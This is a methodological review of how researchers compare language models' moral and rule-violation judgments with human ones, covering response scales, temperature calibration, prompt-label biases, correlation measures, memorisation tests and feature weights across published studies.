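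Showing each participant one version of a case or both can change the result. Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of hindsight in which an act turned out either well or badly. People judged the act more negligent after a bad outcome, but the difference became small when each person saw both outcomes. When each model run included both, the difference disappeared for GPT-4, shrank but stayed large for Claude 2.1, and grew for Llama 2. If a researcher had shown people both outcomes and each model run only one, part of the difference between people and models would have come from the study design.

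### The response scale

When a model's answers barely vary, yes-or-no questions can't show whether it found a case easy or only slightly favored one answer. Almeida and colleagues gave models Knobe's story about the chairman who harms or helps the environment. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 called the harm intentional in every run and the help intentional in none, whereas people only tended to answer that way. A seven-point scale preserves more information about how strongly a model favors an answer.

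On a graded scale, a model may favour certain numbers or positions whatever they mean. Almeida and colleagues cite a test in which an older GPT-3 model described itself as conservative, but as liberal when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Researchers can check for this by reversing the scale in half the runs and then converting those ratings back to the original scale. If the ratings reflect a judgment about the case, the averages for the two halves should agree.

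Even then, a 5 from a model may not mean the same as a 5 from a person, so it is safer to compare how much dirty feet raise the rating than to compare the ratings themselves.

### Attention checks, runs and unusable answers

Psychologists include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious correct answer, to catch people who click without reading. In Study 1A, 3 of the 118 people who finished failed the check. GPT-4o failed it in 62 of 240 runs, while the other three models never failed. Models don't skim out of boredom, but GPT-4o ran at by far the highest temperature, and the added randomness may have caused its wrong answers.

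Nunes and colleagues discarded the failed runs. In a later experiment, only 154 of GPT-4o's first 240 runs were valid, so they added another 120. Adding runs restores the sample size, but the sample may still be skewed if the failed runs would have contained different judgments. In Study 1B, Gemini 3 Flash yielded only 61% of the possible ratings, mostly because the researchers stopped runs that failed the check. GPT-5 Mini yielded 84%, and nearly all its losses were answers without a clear rating. Losses this large are a warning sign, particularly if they are more common under one prompt than another.

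The number of runs determines how precisely we know a model's average rating. Lin suggests continuing until the margin of error is small enough, for example 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. If a model's ratings of a case have a standard deviation of 0.57, meaning that they typically lie about that far from their average, 240 runs give a margin of about 0.07 points. Ten times as many runs would reduce it to about 0.02, but this helps little if another reasonable prompt would move the average by half a point.

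Some answers contain no usable rating. Discarding them does little harm if they are rare and scattered, but they are often concentrated in particular models or topics. In Almeida and colleagues' study of deception, Claude 2.1 wrote long replies instead of ratings 73% of the time, and Llama 2 did so every time, so neither could be compared with people. In a study of consent, Claude 2.1 gave no valid answer in any case about sex, so an average of its other answers would have covered only medical treatment and police entry.

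Researchers can try to prevent refusals, but this may also change the models' other answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Some replies began "I cannot choose", so one version of the prompt told the models never to start a response with "I". When the small model Llama 2 7B gave a valid choice both with and without this instruction, the two choices differed in 87% of cases. It seems better to treat refusals as data and report their share for each kind of case.

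### Why 240 runs are not 240 people

People in a study differ in upbringing and opinions, whereas repeated runs of a model on the same case and prompt all draw from the same probabilities. We can therefore learn a lot about one set of probabilities from 240 runs. Lin grants that runs in fresh conversations may be independent draws from those probabilities, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are.

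The sample size depends on the claim. For a claim about GPT-4o with a particular prompt, 240 runs are plenty. For a claim about language models in general, the sample in Study 1A is four models, and Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. For a claim about rules in general, the sample is four rules. Nunes and colleagues' statistical analysis accounts for the relatedness of the 16 ratings in a run, but it can't make up for having few models and few rules.

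Model answers also tend to vary less than people's, which distorts the usual statistics. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a small change to a case raises the average rating by 0.2 points, both among people and in a model, and we compare two groups of 120. The 0.2-point difference is invented, but the standard deviations below come from Study 1A.

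| | Standard deviation | Cohen's *d* | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.16 | 0.17 | About 18% |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.35 | Under 1% |

The change has the same effect on both averages, yet a researcher would report a significant effect for the model and none for people.

Real studies contain much larger distortions. When Almeida and colleagues showed each run only one outcome in the hindsight study, the outcome's effect on Claude 2.1's negligence ratings had a *d* of 5.77, while the largest effect among people on any question was 0.83. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with models. According to the summary of this line of work in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects,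 but models often produced larger effects than people, and significant ones where the original studies had found none. Such an effect may reflect a real difference between people and models, or a trivial one that became significant because the answers varied so little. Researchers should report the difference in scale points alongside *d*, because it helps to tell these apart.

If all the answers are identical, the standard deviation is zero and *d* cannot be calculated. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) finds that temperature is one of the main causes of the reduced variation.

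### Calibrating the temperature

Earlier researchers often set the temperature to zero, kept the default or picked a value after a few trials. Almeida and colleagues, for example, used 0.85 for Claude 2.1 and 1.2 for GPT-4. It was therefore unclear whether the narrow spread of the models' answers came from the models themselves or from these settings.

Nunes and colleagues tried to choose the temperature at which each model's answers varied about as much as people's. Each of the four rules has a case for every combination of text and purpose, which makes 16 cells. They calculated the standard deviation of people's ratings in each cell, using only the published vignettes. They then divided each model's temperature range into ten settings, starting from zero, and collected ten answers per cell at each setting. If *h* is the human standard deviation in a cell and *s* is the model's, the error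 for that cell is (*s* − *h*)². They averaged this error over the 16 cells and chose the setting with the lowest average.

The table gives the chosen settings and the average spread in the experiment itself.

| | Temperature | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 0.57 |

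The models' ratings still varied less than people's after calibration. The difference was statistically significant only for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, but the other two models' spread was also about 40% smaller than people's, and a non-significant result is weak evidence that their spread matched.

The arithmetic of temperature suggests why it helps so little. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. The invented model described earlier gives the ratings 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.60 at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature raises this only to 0.71, and even if all three ratings were equally likely, it would be 0.82. To vary as much as people, the model would need to give some probability to ratings such as 3 or 4. A very high temperature can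 bring in such unlikely ratings, but it also brings in tokens that aren't ratings.

The setting for Claude 3 is puzzling, since a temperature above 0.4 should have spread its answers further. Perhaps a higher temperature added variation in the wrong cells. Ten answers also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the best setting may have come out ahead partly by chance.

Even if a model's ratings varied as much across runs as human ratings vary across people, the runs would not be equivalent to separate people. People's ratings differ partly because some people are stricter than others, and someone who is strict about dogs is presumably often strict about shoes. A run that produces a high rating for the dog by chance has no such lasting disposition, although the rating stays in the conversation and may influence later answers.

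For some newer models, researchers can't change the temperature or the developers advise against it. In Study 1B, Nunes and colleagues therefore calibrated Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini by reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much text a model may write before answering. The lowest settings, "none" for Gemini and "minimal" for GPT-5 Mini, came closest to matching the spread of people's ratings. The ratings from all four models in that study still varied less than people's.

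### Changing the prompt and the scale

Study 1B mainly tested whether the first results depended on how the researchers had asked for ratings. Nunes and colleagues used four system prompts, two short ones and two longer ones that included instructions on the answer format. They combined each prompt with the original scale, on which 7 meant "strongly agree", and with a reversed scale, on which 7 meant "strongly disagree".

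Text and purpose affected all four models' ratings under every prompt and on both scales. Across prompts, scales and sets of vignettes, the estimated effect of text ranged from 1.75 to 2.72, and that of purpose from 0.80 to 1.19. The wording had some influence on the size of the effects, but text always had a larger effect than purpose.

The researchers also correlated each model's average ratings per cell with the human averages, separately for every combination of prompt, scale and set of vignettes. The lowest correlation was 0.775, for GPT-5 Mini, and the median was about 0.91. A tendency to give high numbers could not have produced these results, because it would have shifted ratings in the wrong direction on the reversed scale.

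### When new labels reverse the answers

Oh and Demberg reached a much less favourable conclusion after repeating a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto with Llama 2 7B. Takemoto had reported that several models share some human preferences about self-driving cars, such as sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The models chose between two outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg got almost the same results with those labels, but when they changed them to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama's apparent preferences reversed.

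Two biases combined to cause this. Llama 2 7B tended to choose "Case 1" under the old labels, and almost always chose "(B)" under the new ones when it gave a valid answer. In the scenarios where group size varied, the first option also spared the larger group about three times as often as the second. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to prefer saving more lives, and one that always picked the second would seem to prefer saving fewer.

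Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt, which differed in labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. They also wrote clear-cut scenarios in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

| Model | Choices that changed with "(A)" and "(B)" | Same choice in all 16 versions | Correct in clear-cut scenarios ("Case" labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
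| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% | 99% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The models answered at a temperature of 0.6, so some choices would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. A model that picks one option 80% of the time will give different answers in 32% of repeated pairs. Oh and Demberg did not repeat the original prompt to measure this variation. But random variation can't explain why a model's overall preferences reversed, and that reversal alone undermines the earlier conclusions about Llama 2 7B.

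Their results are compatible with Study 1B, partly because the cases differ in difficulty. A model may be almost undecided between elderly pedestrians and younger passengers, so that a slight preference for "(B)" determines its answer. The high scores in the clear-cut scenarios support this explanation, at least for the largest model. Half the cells in Study 1B are also clear-cut, since text and purpose agree, and these cells contribute much to the high correlation with people.

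The form of the answer also matters. A small bias can reverse a choice but may move a seven-point rating by only a fraction of a point. Oh and Demberg counted changes in single choices, whereas Nunes and colleagues averaged over many runs before comparing models with people, which removes most of the random variation.

Study 1B also used newer models, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because rewording changed the leading models' responses to Libert and colleagues' workplace dilemmas too.

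Study 1B therefore supports a claim about average ratings of fairly simple rule cases, but it doesn't show that a model's choice in a hard dilemma will stay the same when the labels change. To test a new set of cases, a researcher can combine every version of each case with every label, order and scale, so that no feature of the case always appears in the same position. Lin notes that averaging over these combinations reduces bias if the effects of format roughly cancel out. The results for each format still matter, because an average near the middle of the scale could come from a model that is undecided under every wording or from one that firmly answers "yes" under half of them and "no" under the rest.

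## What agreement between human and model judgments shows

Once researchers have comparable ratings, most measure how closely a model's judgments match people's, and many stop there. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, describe evaluations of models' ethical competence as focused mainly on whether a model can match human judgments of carefully chosen cases. Researchers usually measure the match by correlating the two sets of ratings across cases, but ratings can correlate perfectly and still differ widely.

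### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation coefficient, *r*, tells us how nearly the human and model ratings lie on a straight line when we plot one against the other. Let *h* be people's average rating of a case and *m* the model's, and let *H* and *M* be the averages of these over all the cases. Then

*r* = Σ(*h* − *H*)(*m* − *M*) / √[Σ(*h* − *H*)² × Σ(*m* − *M*)²]

where Σ means adding up over the cases. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, −1 a perfect falling line, and 0 no straight-line relationship.

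Suppose people give five acts average ratings of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 on a seven-point scale of wrongness, and a model gives them 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7. The top and bottom of the fraction are both 7.5, so *r* is exactly 1, even though the ratings differ by 1.2 points on average. People rate the five acts as fairly similar, while the model rates the first as blameless and the last as wrong as the scale allows. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference because the formula subtracts each judge's average and divides by each judge's spread. For the same reason, *r* would also be 1 for a model that rated every act two points higher than people do.

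| Measure | Value in the example | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | Whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together |
| Average difference, counting its sign | 0 | Whether the model is stricter or more lenient overall |
| Average size of the difference | 1.2 | How far apart the ratings are |
| Slope of the line that predicts the model's ratings from people's | 3 | Whether the model exaggerates the differences between cases |
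| Concordance coefficient | 0.6 | Whether the ratings are equal, as well as rising together |

Researchers should report all of these measures, along with the spread of answers to each case and a list of the cases with the largest gaps. The signed difference is 0 here only because the model is too lenient on two acts and too strict on two others, so on its own it would be as misleading as the correlation.

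How well people agree with one another limits how closely any model can match them. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* compared GPT-4o's ratings of how ill patients were with those of three human raters. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.88 against the human ratings for notes on which all three raters agreed, and 0.79 for the larger set on which at least two did. The human raters agreed with each other no better than 0.79.

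### From one high correlation to many gaps

The best-known correlation in this field comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which reported 0.95 between people's moral judgments and those of GPT-3.5. The 464 scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. GPT-3.5 received 16 other scenarios as examples before rating these.

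Dillion and her colleagues called the finding "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend so much on a few visible features, namely intentional action, damage and a vulnerable victim. These features are central to the theory of dyadic morality, which Kurt Gray, a co-author of the paper, helped develop. GPT-3.5 did worse where considerations conflict. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but the model did not, and it rated killing enemies in war as worse than they did. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues replied that moral psychology cannot do without human subjects.

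Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) got a less favourable result for the same model in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They tried to repeat 14 social-science studies but could analyse only eight, and the model reproduced three of those. In the six they could not analyse, its answers to questions about matters such as politics and moral philosophy hardly varied from run to run, as if each question had one correct answer.

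Almeida and colleagues then repeated eight studies of moral and legal judgment with four newer models. One of the studies used Knobe's story about the chairman, which has too few versions for a correlation. For the other seven, the table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's average answers. An asterisk marks correlations that could easily be due to chance, and a dash means that the model gave too few usable answers.

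| What respondents judged | Gemini Pro | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a deception is forbidden, allowed or required | 0.82 | – | 0.96 | – |
| Which considerations matter morally | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| A risky act, after learning one outcome | 0.44* | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| A risky act, after seeing both outcomes | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
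| Whether consent was valid | 0.13* | – | 0.58* | 0.39* |
| Who caused an event | 0.24* | −0.01* | 0.68 | 0.40* |

Agreement varies so much from row to row that a single figure for a model's "moral alignment" would mean little. Some of the figures are also imprecise. The consent study correlates only nine averages, so GPT-4's correlation of 0.58 is compatible with true values from −0.14 to 0.90.

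The models' answers about consent differ from people's in a way that chance doesn't explain. In that study, some characters think a request through before agreeing to it, some could but don't bother, and some can't. People rated consent from those who couldn't as least valid (4.8 on average), but they rated consent from those who didn't bother (6.4) at least as highly as consent from those who thought it through (6.0). The models instead rated consent as less valid when the person hadn't bothered to think. Most philosophers and lawyers would expect the models' pattern, because the standard view is that valid consent has to be autonomous. Perhaps the models learned how scholars write about consent, which may differ from how most people judge it.

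Correlations can also be high even when models and people judge differently. GPT-4's correlation with people on deception was 0.96, but it gave the same answer in every run for six of the nine cases, while at least a tenth of the human respondents departed from the expected answer in every case. In the study of moral considerations, all four models gave less weight to loyalty than people did. The correlations were highest for respondents who saw both outcomes of a risky act, although learning the outcome affected the models in very different ways in that study. These correlations may be so high because some questions asked for a percentage and others for a rating on a short scale, so any judge who followed the instructions would give high numbers to the same questions as people did.

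When models and people showed the same effect, it was usually stronger in the models. Three of the four models blamed the chairman more than people did for harming the environment and praised him more for helping it. Learning the outcome of a risky act shifted some models' judgments by up to 5.97 standard deviations, far more than people's. The small variation in the models' judgments inflates that figure, but it can't explain the extra blame and praise.

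Matthew Grizzard and co-workers looked for such gaps by comparing two models, an early GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people in each of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models differed clearly from people in 52 of the 60 situations. They rated good and neutral acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, so the models gave the same score to many situations that people rated differently.

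Despite this, a correlation can be high because it depends on which cases the researcher includes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reused 30 of Dillion's scenarios with new ratings on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and GPT-4o-mini's averages correlated with people's at 0.99. People's average ratings were about −2 or lower for 14 of the acts and 2.4 or higher for the other 16. The published averages imply that a judge who gave every bad act −4 and every good act +4 would also score 0.99.

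GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate with people's at about −0.1 within the 16 good acts and about 0.6 within the 14 bad acts. People's average ratings of the good acts all lie within a point of each other, which leaves little variation to predict. Even so, the overall correlation of 0.99 almost entirely reflects the model's ability to tell good acts, such as helping a man in a wheelchair across the road, from bad ones, such as whipping a pony. The full set of 464 scenarios probably included more middling acts, which would make Dillion's 0.95 harder to reach just by telling good acts from bad.

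### Changing the meaning, or changing the words

All these comparisons used already published cases, so the models may have memorised some of the answers. Dillion and colleagues report checking for this. Two later studies tested for memorisation by altering the cases, and their results support different conclusions.

Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 scenarios while keeping most of the words, sometimes by altering a single letter. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the altered sentences. Four models, including Centaur, rated both. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on about ten million answers from people in psychology experiments. In the instructions, the researchers warned both people and models that some of the behaviour might seem bizarre and that this was not a mistake.

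| Original act, and the change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut in a marathon in order to win → runs in order to win | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Campaigns to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cuts off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Sets traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

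Across the 30 pairs, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama 3.1's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. People's ratings of eight acts switched from good to bad or the reverse, but none of GPT-4o-mini's did. Its ratings of the altered sentences correlated with people's at 0.53. People's ratings of the *original* sentences predicted their ratings of the altered ones just as well (0.54), so GPT-4o-mini did no better than if it had ignored the changes.

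Some of the altered sentences are poor tests because they describe absurd situations, such as a man stopping his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens, or someone shutting the elevator on an elderly mosquito. People's ratings of many altered acts average close to zero with a wide spread, which suggests that they disagreed about how to judge them. A model might also read such a sentence as a garbled version of the familiar one, whatever its instructions. But running a marathon to win is an ordinary act, and GPT-4o-mini still rated it near the worst end of the scale.

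The evidence is weaker for the other two recent models. The correlation between original and altered ratings was higher for Llama 3.1 (0.80) and Centaur (0.83) than for people (0.54), but neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In a second analysis, however, the changes affected these models differently from people.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models extend what they have learned to sentences with similar words, and shouldn't be expected to extend it to sentences with similar meanings. Their results don't establish that the models remembered these scenarios, because a model that had never seen them would make the same errors if it reacted to the general associations of a sentence about prisoners or beards.

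In Study 1A, Nunes and colleagues instead changed the words and tried to keep the meaning. For each published vignette about the four rules, they wrote a matching one. In one original, Joe brings his unruly dog into a restaurant that bans dogs, and in the new version Vicky brings her noisy one. A naughty monkey became a squawking parrot. The four models' training data ended by May 2024, before the new vignettes were online, so it could not have included people's answers to them.

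A rule's text and purpose both affected how people and all four models rated the new vignettes. The researchers had also preregistered a prediction that people and models would treat the old and new vignettes the same way, but this was wrong. Breaking the wording of a rule raised people's violation ratings by 3.08 points in the old vignettes and by 2.78 in the new ones. In the models, the same effect fell from 3.1–4.2 points to 2.6–3.5. Some unintended feature of the new vignettes reduced the effect of the wording.

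Nunes and colleagues find this striking, and recall does not easily explain it. A model that copied old ratings, as Ben does, would rate both sets the same, and the effect of wording wouldn't fall. In Study 1B, newer models also matched people's average ratings more closely on the new vignettes than on the old ones. We would expect the opposite if their agreement came from having read the old vignettes. However, the new vignettes were also online by then.

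The shared fall is only modest evidence, because among people it was small (0.3 points) and only just significant (*p* = 0.036). If the human fall was a fluke, the models still had an even chance of moving in the same direction. The four models also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement on the direction does not amount to four independent confirmations. In the new vignettes, the models gave the rule's purpose considerably more weight, and the paper reports no such change among people.

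| | Schröder and colleagues | Nunes and colleagues, Study 1A |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Meaning, with most words kept | Words, with meaning roughly kept |
| Judgment | How ethical an act is | Whether someone broke a rule |
| Human sample | 374 people | 115 people |
| Models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Centaur | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B |
| Main result | Ratings moved much less in models than in people | Text and purpose mattered in both |
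| What it rules out | That close agreement on familiar sentences guarantees agreement on altered ones | That the agreement comes only from recalling published answers |

The two results are compatible, because a model may fail to notice that "wrongfully" has become "rightfully" and still apply a no-dogs rule sensibly to a parrot. Model strength explains part of the difference, since GPT-4o-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-4o. It probably does not explain all of the difference, because Llama 3.2 90B is essentially Llama 3.1 70B with image processing added, although the two teams may have used versions with different later training.

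The task probably matters as well. Each vignette in Study 1A states the rule and the reason for it, which draws attention to the two features that should decide the answer. The sentences in the rewording study don't highlight the deciding features, and the word that matters may be one of twenty. Some vignettes in Study 1A also differ by only a few words, such as those about a noisy pet dog and a well-behaved service dog, and the models rated them differently, so models of this generation did not simply ignore meaning. None of the four models in the rewording study was among the strongest available in 2025, so its results don't show how often current models would make the same mistakes.

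### A shared bias against machine drivers

New cases can also show whether a model shares people's biases. People tend to judge a machine more harshly than a human who causes the same harm. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this bias in answers collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023.

They began with a published story in which a partly automated car kills a pedestrian. Chinese participants in the original study blamed the automated system and its manufacturer slightly more than a human driver (7.9 against 7.4 out of 10). GPT-4 did the same (9.0 against 8.3), but GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference. To rule out copying, the researchers then wrote a new story. On a cold and windy day, a supermarket's delivery vehicle, driven by either a person or a fully automated system, swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lane. The delivery vehicle goes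 out of control and kills a pedestrian. The researchers gave the story to 259 people in China and ran 234 conversations with each model.

| Blame in the new story (1–10) | Human driver | Machine driver | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 3.05 |

Both models' answers put more blame on the machine, as people's did. GPT-4's effect is about twice as large as people's in points on the scale, but five times as large in standard deviations because its answers varied so little.

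The bias is harder to interpret because the human and machine versions of the question asked about different parties. In the human version, respondents rated the driver alone, while in the machine version they rated "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" together. A respondent who thinks companies should answer for their products could blame the pair more without being prejudiced against machines. When the researchers used other published stories and asked about the driverless car by itself, both models tended to hold it less responsible than a human driver.

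Chu and colleagues nevertheless suspect that people and models arrive at the shared bias in different ways. They consider three explanations that psychologists have proposed for people. The first is that harm by a machine arouses stronger negative feelings. GPT-4 did report stronger ones, but the researchers doubt that a system without feelings can rely on them. The second is that people see the machine's action as more intentional. American participants in an earlier study did, whereas both models rated the driverless car's action as less intentional than the human's in most of the same stories. The third concerns how much agency people attribute to machines, which the models never mentioned when they gave reasons.

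The mismatch over intention is the strongest of these points because it is a difference in how people and models interpret the same case. If people are harsher because they see more intention, GPT-4 must be harsher for some other reason. But nobody has established that this is why people are harsher. In the new story, people reported no more negative feeling about the machine's crash than about the human's, so feelings don't explain their harsher judgments either, and the researchers didn't ask about intention there. We can't know that two mechanisms differ without knowing at least one of them, and the human one is still uncertain. What the models didn't mention is even weaker evidence, since a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its rating.

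### From the same features to the same steps

The researchers chose whether a visitor's feet were dirty or whether a machine was driving, so when ratings change with that choice, the choice must have caused the change. If people's ratings and a model's change in the same direction, and no model could have seen the cases before, then both are sensitive to the same features. This is the coarsest of the four levels of similarity, but a memorised list of answers would not produce it.

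Humans and models can agree in their moral judgments without taking the same steps to reach them. We could not tell Clara from Anna however many new visitors came, just as we could not use correct predictions about line-cutting to choose between voting and XGBoost.

Differences between ratings are also an unreliable guide to differences in process. A fourth judge, Dora, takes the same steps as Anna but gives more weight to the purpose of the rule. Anna's rating is 1 + 4*t* + 2*p*, and Dora's is 1 + 3*t* + 3*p*. Their ratings differ by one point on new shoes and one point on filthy feet. Over the four visitors, Dora's ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with Anna's, lower than Ben's correlation of 1, even though Ben never thinks about purpose.

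## Comparing the considerations that go with each judgment

Researchers look for differences in weight, like the one between Anna and Dora, in two ways. They can estimate how much each feature of a case, such as dirty feet, shifts the verdict. They can also collect subjective ratings, such as how hostile someone's motive seems, and see how these relate to the verdict.

### How much each feature shifts the verdict

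The simplest way to estimate a consideration's weight is to subtract the average rating of the cases without it from the average rating of the cases with it. Anna gives the four visitors 7, 5, 3 and 1. She averages 6 for the two who break the rule's wording and 2 for the two who don't, so breaking the wording adds 4 points. She averages 5 for the two who defeat the rule's purpose and 3 for the other two, so defeating the purpose adds 2 points. Dora's ratings are 7, 4, 4 and 1, and the same subtraction gives 3 points for each consideration. The method recovers both women's weights exactly. But it also gives Ben weights of 4 and 2, although he never thinks about purpose.

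*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Twenty of the papers were about who or what caused an event (144 stories), and four were about whether a harmful act was morally permissible (62 stories). Two experts labelled the features of each story, and 25 people answered each story's question with yes or no. In one story, a teenager is about to accidentally set off explosives that would bring a building down on him, you and a crowd. You can stop him only by dropping a cinderblock on his head. The experts labelled his death as inevitable, as a means of saving the others, and as the result of personal force. Seventy-two percent of people said that dropping the block was permissible.

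Nie and colleagues estimated the effect of inevitability by taking the average share of "yes" answers in stories where the victim would have died anyway and subtracting the average share in stories where the harm was avoidable. For models, they used the probability of "yes" instead of the share. Several features affected people and models differently.

| Feature of the moral story | People | Models |
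|---|---|---|
| The act requires personal force | Less permissible | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 agreed |
| The harm is a side effect, not a means | More permissible | No clear effect in any model |
| The act also saves the person who does it | More permissible | Claude leaned the same way; ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way |

These estimates can be wrong when some combinations of considerations occur more often than others. The subtraction works for Anna because every combination of text and purpose occurs exactly once. If we leave out the visitor in new shoes, it gives her weights of 5 and 4 instead of 4 and 2. The moral stories in *MoCa* came from four papers with different designs, so stories with personal force may also have differed from the rest in other ways. People and models judged the same stories, so the selection of stories doesn't explain the gaps between them, but a gap attributed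 to personal force may be due to another feature of those stories.

A model can also recognise a feature without weighing it as people do. Given a few examples, an older GPT-3.5 model correctly labelled 71% of the moral features and 86% of the causal ones in the stories.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) wrote new stories and systematically varied five features taken from psychological theories of blame: whether someone acted intentionally, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The platoon leader knowingly picks the one that workers are cleaning. A soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order. The models rated how responsible and how blameworthy each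 of the three was, from "no" to "high".

The 32 models in the study agreed only partly with the human answers, and larger models tended to agree more. But the human answers came from two psychology experts, and Yu and colleagues dropped every question on which the two disagreed. The comparison therefore covers cases that experts find clear and does not show how ordinary people weigh the five features.

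### Asking for the intermediate judgments

An expert's label describes the case as the expert sees it. A respondent may doubt that the teenager would have died anyway, in which case the label "inevitable" doesn't describe what that respondent was judging. Subjective ratings avoid this problem because they record how the case seems to the respondent.

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt with a language model in *When to Make Exceptions*. They collected 148 cases about rules against cutting in line, interfering with a neighbour's property, and "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. Many of the line cases came from the study of line-cutting at the deli, the bathroom and the airport. Before giving a verdict, the model, InstructGPT, answered a series of questions about the rule's purpose, whether the act would defeat that purpose, and what people stood to gain or lose.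 Each answer was added to the prompt for the next question. The last question was whether, taking all this into account, it was OK to break the rule.

The researchers compared some of the intermediate answers with annotated ones using the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a judge finds more of the cases that belong in a category and puts fewer others there.

| Intermediate question | InstructGPT | Random guessing |
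|---|---|---|
| How much harm would the act do? | 55 | 35 |
| How much benefit would it bring? | 44 | 27 |
| Does it fit the purpose of the rule? | 37 | 42 |

InstructGPT did better than chance on harm and benefit but not on purpose, although its plain accuracy on purpose was slightly better than guessing (40% against 37%). Jin and colleagues also had answers from 100 people about the smallest sum a stranger would have to offer a man called Hank for permission to damage his property in each of ten ways, such as painting his mailbox blue or demolishing his house. InstructGPT estimated these sums much less accurately than the costs of more general actions, with an average error of 1.77 against 0.71 on a logarithmic scale.

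Whether the questions improved the model's predictions of human verdicts depends on the measure.

| | Verdict only | After the intermediate questions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 53.9 | 64.5 |
| Accuracy | 64.4% | 66.1% |
| Share of errors that were too strict | 98.5% | 67.0% |
| Average error against the share of people who said yes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 1.59 | 3.20 |

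When asked only for a verdict, InstructGPT nearly always stuck to the rule. In 61% of these cases, most people did too, so this strategy gives decent accuracy but a poor F1 score. The intermediate questions made the model allow more exceptions, which raised its F1 score by more than ten points but its accuracy by less than two. Almost all of the F1 gain came from the line-cutting cases, where the score rose from 42 to 62. F1 hardly changed for property damage.

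With the questions, InstructGPT's predictions were no closer to the share of people who would allow each act, and its cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, doubled. Giving "yes" and "no" equal probability in every case would score about 0.69, far better than InstructGPT with or without the questions.

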